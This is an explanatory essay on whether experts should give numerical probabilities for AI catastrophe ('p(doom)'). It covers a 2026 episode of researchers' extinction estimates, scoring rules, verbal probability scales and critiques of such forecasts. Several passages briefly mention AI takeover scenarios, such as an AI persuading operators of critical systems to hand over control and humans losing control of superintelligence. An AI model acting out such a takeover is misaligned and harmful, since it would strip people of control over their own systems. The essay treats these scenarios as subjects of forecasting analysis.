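# Whether to give confident probabilities for catastrophic technological outcomes

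## What it means to put a probability on a catastrophe

People who warn that a technology may cause a disaster sometimes give a probability, and others object to this. The dispute today is mostly about artificial intelligence, where the number is nicknamed p(doom). It is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often but not always meaning human extinction. AI researchers had traded such estimates for years before one of these estimates reached a very large audience in September 2026.

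### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the news site GDN Online, he also called the risk from present models "low" and did not explain how later ones would kill everybody.

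Some writers combined Hubinger's ten-year period, which runs to September 2036, with Coxon's decade, which ends in 2030 at the latest. Chen (2026) did so in the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030". Larger outlets mostly kept Hubinger's period, including Fox Business, in McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), and the BBC, in opening lines reproduced by Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's sentence.

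The change of date makes a substantial difference. If the risk ran at a constant rate, a 10% chance over the decade would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9^0.43, since 4.3 of the ten years fall before then). Conversely, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the decade. Hubinger probably expects the rate to rise, since he worries about systems that do not exist yet, and in that case his own figure for the end of 2030 would be below 4.4%.

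Responding to the claim, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, as speaking of a "doom loop". In the same account, the AI researcher Gary Marcus knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, and David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused until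 someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of it could be marketing. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty, Gaydio reported. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be, and he declined to argue for any position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026).

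Other critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise, and that no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but he credited Hubinger with at least naming an event, "kill all humans".

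### What the number is a probability of

Many p(doom) figures lack even that. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's who joined the exchange, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In response, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. Even Hubinger's sentence is imprecise. Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone is the chance that it becomes able to, but most readers took him to mean the chance that it will.

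The same percentage can therefore refer to different outcomes. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In 2023, Christiano gave the same range for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, according to Bove's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). The table compares these with a few other forecasts, including one from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, and one from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for experts and experienced forecasters.

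| Forecaster | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | none stated | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none reported | none reported | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | none reported | Axios |
| Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, many or most humans dead | none reported | none reported | Bove |
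| AI forecasters, 2026 | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050 | none reported | Harford |
| Specialists in existential risk, 2022 (median) | 4.75% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | none reported | Shendruk |
| Experts surveyed by MIT and Queensland researchers | 21.5% | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | "current business path" | Scribner |

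Some of these disagreements are only apparent. Amodei's 25% is compatible with a 4.75% chance of extinction, because things can go very badly with most people still alive. Other disagreements remain even after allowing for differences in wording. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so anyone who puts more than 10% on the first outcome must put more than 10% on the second. The AI forecasters put less than 5% on the second, so they and Hubinger cannot both be right about how strongly the evidence points to disaster.

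A single forecaster can also give contradictory answers when two questions are worded differently. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5%, and the chance that it does so by escaping human control at 10%. These answers are inconsistent because the second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as the event it describes. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose strict controls, and considers the two responses equally likely. Their overall probability is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. They could honestly give their p(doom) as 20%, 11% or 2%, depending on what the question assumes about controls.

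### Subjective probability and how to grade it

A figure like Hubinger's is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not the event can repeat. Nobody can get a probability of human extinction by counting past cases. One way to interpret a probability of 10% is that the person expects the event as strongly as drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. Two people can assign different probabilities on the same evidence, but each must still follow the rules of arithmetic, so that the probabilities of an event and of its absence add up to 1.

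The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that events given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

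Scoring rules grade calibration and usefulness together. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score = (p − o)², where lower is better
- Log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not, where closer to zero is better

A forecaster's overall Brier or log score is the average over many forecasts. Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a person who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Under the log score, where higher is better, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which also peaks at p = q.

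A plausible scoring rule can still encourage people to misreport their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), someone who believes 10% and says so would expect a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, but would expect only 0.10 by saying 0%. Under this rule, people would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0% for every risk they thought less likely than not.

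For a worked example, take ten possible accidents, one of which happens. Anna gave each of them 10% and Ben gave each 1%.

- Anna's average Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.090, and Ben's is (9 × 0.0001 + 0.9801) / 10 = 0.098.
- Anna's average log score is (9 ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 10 = −0.33, and Ben's is (9 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) / 10 = −0.47.

The Brier score barely separates them, although Ben's probability was ten times too low. The log score separates them more clearly and would give minus infinity to anyone who had said 0%. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters a good deal for rare disasters.

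Brier scoring works poorly for forecasts of extinction. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, and a score requires a single number. Suppose he meant exactly 10%. If humanity is still here in September 2036, his Brier score will be 0.01, and someone who said 1% will get 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and survival would be only weak evidence for one forecast over the other, since the first made it 90% likely and the second 99%. If humanity is gone, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. The AI risk project that Tetlock has since joined also asks about smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, because survivors could check those forecasts.

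### Three meanings of "confident"

Critics often call p(doom) figures too confident, and they can mean quite different things by it.

A probability can be confident in the sense that it lies near 0 or 1. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability at 99.99%, as Scribner notes, and Lambert's dismissal of complete extinction is about as confident in the opposite direction. A forecast of 10% is not confident in this sense.

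Calling a probability "confident" can also mean that the forecaster holds to a narrow range around the number. Someone who says 10% and would reject both 8% and 12% claims to know far more than someone who says 10% but would find 1% or 40% nearly as reasonable, yet both give the same figure. Axios observes that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders can't tell that from the number alone.

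Confidence can also mean an assertive tone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought Coxon's "authoritative confidence" helped his post to spread, though Coxon had given no probability. Hinton gives a probability of 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is making "a wild guess". Gold's complaint is also about assertiveness, since it concerns the authority that listeners grant to a number from someone with Hubinger's job title. It may be a fair objection to how Hubinger spoke, but it doesn't show that 10% is too high.

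### Prediction, warning and conditional forecast

A prediction is a claim about what will happen all things considered, including whatever people do to prevent it, while a warning is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. If people heed a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been correct, but a prediction of the same disaster would have been wrong. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition is met, and nobody can grade it unless the condition is met. Christiano made such a forecast during the September episode, though without a number. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it before alignment methods become more robust.

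Hubinger's sentence is unconditional and reads as a prediction, but much of the public took it as an alarm. Maxwell's added words about safeguards made it an explicit warning, perhaps as he intended. His post leaves unclear whether the 10% already accounts for the laws and treaties that alarmed readers might demand, and a forecast can change its own outcome by changing what people do.

There are four views on what people in Hubinger's position should do. Some think they should state the number, because phrases like "a serious risk" hide disagreements and nobody can score them for accuracy. Others accept such numbers in conversation but not in policy, since no one has shown that they reflect knowledge. A third group would replace the single number with separate reports of how much evidence there is and how much is missing. A fourth would give the warning and the reasons for it without a number.

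## The case for stating a number

Anyone who warns of a catastrophe already has some idea how likely it is. People who favor stating a number argue that a percentage conveys that idea better than an adjective. They don't claim that the percentage is a measurement. To them, "10%" means roughly the same as "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore" and is harder to misunderstand.

### Probabilities for events that happen at most once

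Scott Alexander has defended this view at length on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He starts with an uncontroversial example, in which a team of experts studies every plan for reaching Mars and concludes, without a formal model, that people probably won't land there before 2050. That conclusion is useful, but a space agency will then ask how unlikely a landing is, because it may plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance. "Very unlikely" is too vague, since it also describes reaching Pluto by 2050, or even the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. If the team came up with enough phrases to separate these cases and made sure everyone understood them the same way, it would have recreated the percentage scale in less convenient terms.

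The usual objection is that probability applies only to things that repeat, such as draws from an urn. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the answer that every event is unique in some respect. Whether an event counts as a repetition depends on its reference class, the set of past events with which someone compares it. Alexander answers with a hypothetical example in which Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a president's impeachment a 17% chance. He argues that this number is useful because the team's forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. He says that anyone who still denies it is a probability may call it a "shmrobability", so long as they treat it exactly like one.

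Alexander's argument works well for impeachments, because people can check Samotsvety's record on political questions. But he also lists a 20% "shmrobability" that AI destroys all humans before 2100, and nobody has a record on such questions that would show that this figure has the same properties.

Critics also complain that giving a number for something as poorly understood as AI implies knowledge that nobody has. Alexander replies that a probability describes how likely an outcome is, not how much information the estimate is based on. He compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased towards an unknown side, and an unidentified process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes he has secretly labeled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although the person guessing knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unidentified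 process. Answers in plain language also leave out the amount of evidence. He would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of good studies, and also "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has even proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

He is right about what a probability means, but the missing information matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose the fair coin and the suspect coin each land heads ten times in a row. The chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin, but for the suspect coin it is now 11/12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. Two people who both say 10% about AI may also differ greatly in how much next year's news should change their estimates. Most people who saw Evan Hubinger's figure in a headline could not ask him what it was based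 on.

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics. He says someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that this sounds absurd only because everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The 50% is doubtful because destruction and survival lack the symmetry that justifies it for the coins, where swapping the labels changes nothing. Someone who divided the future into extinction, collapse and survival could argue just as well for one third. Alexander's broader point doesn't depend on the 50%, though, since everyone has some relevant knowledge.

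A product manager at Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, made a related case in reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. One example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the preceding weeks, *Foreign Policy* said Moscow probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera said it would not happen. Metaculus users gave it 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it began. Changes of opinion are much easier to follow in those figures than in the headlines. But the forecasts of 34% and 45% earned Brier scores of 0.44 and 0.30, both worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50%. Their accuracy can be scored this way only because the forecasters gave numbers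 instead of phrases like "distinct possibility".

### How readers understand words

Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had tried to abolish Biden's phrase almost sixty years earlier. He explained his campaign in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 an estimate had told policymakers to consider an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had approved it while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

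His remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to ranges:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

When the evidence supported no estimate of the odds, Kent wanted analysts to write "possible", with no adjective, to signal that readers should prepare for the event anyway. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted his efforts to quantify judgments, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". According to a later headnote to the essay, those efforts "did not prevail".

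Vague wording may have contributed to a disaster a decade after the Yugoslav estimate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement. Analysts can also misunderstand one another. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* (Heuer, 1999) describes an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and, when asked, put the chance at 30%. A colleague who had helped prepare the same article put it at 80%.

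In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports with phrases such as "very likely". They asked each person for the lowest and highest probability the phrase might mean, then compared that range with the official one. The two ranges overlapped by 32% on average when readers saw the phrase alone, and by 66% when the definition followed it in brackets. Linking to a table of definitions raised the overlap only to 39%. About half the readers never opened the table, but even among those who did, the overlap was 44%. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely", which is a problem for warnings about rare disasters.

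Specialists can disagree just as much about the vocabulary of their own field. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche, possibly because a 10% chance of an avalanche is already high for someone deciding whether to ski. The meaning of probability words seems to depend partly on how severe the outcome is, so a listener who hears that extinction is "a serious risk" can't tell how much "serious" describes the odds rather than the outcome.

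### What rounding loses

Numbers are of little use if the forecaster can't tell 60% from 70%. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 volunteers, who had answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers made the forecasts coarser by replacing each one with the midpoint of the range it fell in. With three equal ranges, a forecast of 80% becomes 83.3%, and with two it becomes 75%. If the extra precision carried no information, the coarser forecasts should have scored just as well.

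They scored worse, and the table gives the increase in the Brier score, where a higher score means a less accurate forecast. The seven categories come from the official US intelligence scale. The three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. The two categories correspond to verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven categories: mean (median) | Three categories: mean (median) | Two categories: mean (median) |
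|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% (0.9%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were already so good. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625.

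These results count heavily against a bare "likely" or "unlikely". They count much less against a scale of seven phrases, which reduced the accuracy of the forecasters as a whole by less than 1%. In practice the loss from phrases is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that readers take each phrase to mean exactly the midpoint of its official range, and the readers Wintle and colleagues tested did not.

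The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. That is coarser than Alexander suggests when he writes that the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% carries information, although Friedman and colleagues deliberately used a conservative test. They also found that education and numeracy did not predict who could use finer categories, but that an hour of training in probability helped, so Kent's poets could presumably have learned to use them.

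The study has two limits as evidence about p(doom). The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions from their data about horizons of several years. The results were also mixed for forecasts below 14%, where many p(doom) figures lie. Superforecasters still lost accuracy when the researchers replaced all such forecasts with a single value near 7%. For all volunteers together, this rounding worsened the mean Brier score by 3.4% but improved the median by 0.5%, and it improved both the mean and the median log score. So there is good evidence of a meaningful difference between an ordinary forecaster's 30% and 60%, but not between their 3% and 10%.

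### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes avoid giving figures because they fear that admitting how uncertain the figures are will damage their credibility. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that the damage depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range around it, and some were also told in words that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

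Across four such experiments with 4,249 participants, adding a range lowered trust in the figure by about 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the figure hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with the verbal statement (0.21). The researchers then ran a test with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the unemployment rate of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians was not measurably lower.

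This is encouraging for people who want to publish a range, but statisticians have measured present unemployment, whereas a p(doom) is a forecast. Ranges may be less well received in forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites an experiment on estimates of future COVID-19 deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Every participant in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues saw at least one figure, so those experiments don't show whether an expert who gives a probability of extinction earns more or less trust than one who gives none.

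### The probability implied by a decision

Governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anyone offers them a probability. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this point in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He says that recent hearings and workshops on AI have assumed that the risks are large enough to matter, and that people seldom state the belief they start from. The Metaculus product manager raised the same issue with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had called the risk "negligible" and recommended policies compatible with a range of estimates, by asking them which range they meant.

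A decision about whether to pay for a safety measure implies a probability of disaster. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the disaster has probability p without the measure, the measure saves p × 0.5 × $1 trillion on average.

| Probability of disaster | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 billion | $49 billion |
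| 1% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

The measure breaks even when p equals its cost divided by the loss it prevents, which is 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2%. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the measure as poor value is acting as if the probability were below 0.2%, even if nobody in the government has named one. The decision shows only which side of the threshold the probability is on, and a government may also have reasons outside this calculation, such as a better use for the billion or a legal bar.

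The measure is worth its $1 billion cost whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 12%, so arguing over those figures would be pointless for this decision. At 0.1%, it is not worth the cost. A measure with the same effect that cost $100 billion would break even at 20%, so someone who believed in a 10% risk should oppose it on these grounds. The effect of the measure matters as much as p does. If the $1 billion bought only a 1% reduction in the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 10%, and people would then have good reason to argue about whether Hubinger's figure was too high.

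Verbal scales work worst for decisions like the first one. The lowest phrase on the official US intelligence scale covers probabilities from 1% to 5%, and Kent's lowest covers about 2% to 12%. Neither scale has a phrase for smaller, nonzero probabilities. An adviser who thinks the risk is 0.05% and one who thinks it is 4% might both call it "remote", although only the second should want the measure. In a similar example from Heuer, an ambassador reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy. He may do very little if he takes this to mean one in a hundred, but a good deal if he takes it to mean one in four.

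Numbers can express such differences, but people may not be able to judge differences that small. Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and the ordinary forecasters in the rounding study got no clear benefit from making finer distinctions below 14%. So although the calculation gives a strong reason to ask an adviser for a rough order of magnitude, it gives much less reason to trust the answer.

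### What a number adds to the reasons

Alexander disagrees with the common complaint that people quote probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Critics say that good arguments about AI should persuade by themselves and that a percentage won't improve bad ones. Alexander thinks a quoted probability is a different kind of statement, a claim about what a well-informed person concluded. Reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming, and anyone who wants the argument can go and read it.

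This reply answers only part of the complaint. A listener who has already weighed Bengio's arguments should be wary of treating his 20% as further evidence, because the figure largely sums up those arguments and the listener would be counting them twice. For a listener who hasn't studied them, the figure is only as reliable as Bengio's judgment on such questions, which critics doubt. A bare 10% also doesn't show which measures would reduce the risk. Karger argues that policymakers can't easily act on a "black box number" from a group of forecasters and will find it easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms involved.

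A number shows how the speaker weighs the reasons, in a form that other people can check for consistency. The Metaculus reply contains an accidental example, a hypothetical skeptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, ten times the total risk the skeptic stated. Nobody could have found the mistake if the skeptic had said only that the risk was negligible, that an attack was unlikely and that it would be somewhat worrying.

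## The case against using such numbers in policy

The Metaculus product manager was answering *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor made that argument. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on present estimates of extinction risk from AI, because they think nobody has good grounds for any particular figure. Better evidence could change that, although they don't expect it soon. They largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They don't mind if researchers forecast extinction as an academic exercise or if companies use the results, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

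Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability carries no weight by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for the evidence. They say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with past frequencies, a reliable model, or personal judgment, and they find all three inadequate for estimating the risk of extinction by AI.

### No past cases to count

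Most estimates of risk rest on past frequencies. A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who might be grouped by city, age or type of car. The estimate depends on the group chosen, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest it might vary by only 20% or so, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

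People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters are most unsure whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it, and that none of these classes bears on either question.

Alexander agrees that choosing a reference class is difficult. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, he shows how easily people can pick one that suits their conclusion. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near 0%. But more intelligent species have replaced earlier relatives of ours about a dozen times, and by his account they wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither comparison is close,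 because most of the inventions could not have killed everyone even in principle, and no earlier species designed its successor.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat similarity to past events as a matter of degree and accept that earlier breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative lessons. But when one plausible reference class gives a probability of 0% and another gives 100%, the choice of class determines the estimate, and a skeptic will dispute that choice.

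### No theory, and the contrast with asteroids

A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ever ended a civilization, yet scientists can estimate the chance that one will:

1. They count small impacts, of which they have observed thousands.
2. They work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises.
3. They extend that relationship to energies nobody has observed.
4. They use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

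Suppose, for illustration, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year and that each tenfold rise in energy makes them ten times rarer. An impact with a million times the energy should then happen about once in a million years. This extrapolation is reasonable because the same physical laws apply to large and small rocks.

Extrapolating from smaller events works much less well for human behavior. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tried it on terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years that found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks that deadly. Extending this relationship to the whole of humanity gives about a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years, a figure titotal advises against taking very seriously. The relationship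 held over about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation extends it over another seven. The exponent that describes how quickly deadlier attacks become rarer also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven factors of ten, that difference alone changes the result by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

Deaths caused by AI would be an even worse basis, since there are too few to establish a trend and they involve today's systems, not the future ones people fear. Some forecasters have tried theory instead, assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain and estimating how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those used to estimate asteroid risk. Even if forecasters correctly predicted the date of human-level AI, they still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

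One standard formula calculates risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The exposure here is at most all human lives from some date onward, but Benthall objects that "AI" is too imprecise a term to identify the hazard.

Asteroid risk also has a clear baseline, the danger if nobody intervenes, which astronomers can calculate. As titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect a large asteroid, but a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that policymakers can leave this out because they want to know the baseline. It is unclear what "nobody intervenes" would mean for AI, since AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable to satisfy customers who want products that work. A forecaster can give a separate probability for each policy, but must then justify several numbers.

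### The spread of expert judgment

Without past cases or a theory, a probability rests on the forecaster's judgment, and judgments about extinction differ widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, but the middle half of the AI experts still ranged from 0.25% to 12% on the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters had a median of 0.38%, and three quarters of them were at or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, participants suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

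Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who gives no explanation. They say skill at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone credible about aliens, and they calculate that a habit of overstating very rare risks would be practically undetectable in a forecaster's record.

The blogger titotal suggests several reasons for the spread. One is that probabilities have no natural bounds. Anyone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is far below 20 billion and far above a few thousand, which limits the error. Guesses about extinction have no comparable limits, and in one survey AI experts' answers for the next five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

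The wording of the question can have a similarly large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median answers for extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop for AI. The examples may have pulled people toward tiny numbers, just as percentages may have pulled them toward large ones. Either way, the answers of people with a definite view of the risk would not have shifted so far. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weaker evidence about experts.

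Trying to be modest can also distort an estimate. The blogger imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. The friend feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

Dividing a question into steps can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5^6 is about 1.6%). A 75% chance at each stage would have given 18%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

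Shendruk argues that combining the forecasts wouldn't help, because it turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. That claim is too strong if forecasters make independent mistakes, since those partly cancel out. But an average keeps any error that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters share a tendency to overestimate.

The spread matters more for some decisions than for others. The hypothetical $1 billion safety measure discussed earlier broke even at a 0.2% risk, so it would be worth buying at either group's median. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost far more, and whether it was worth the cost could well depend on which group was right.

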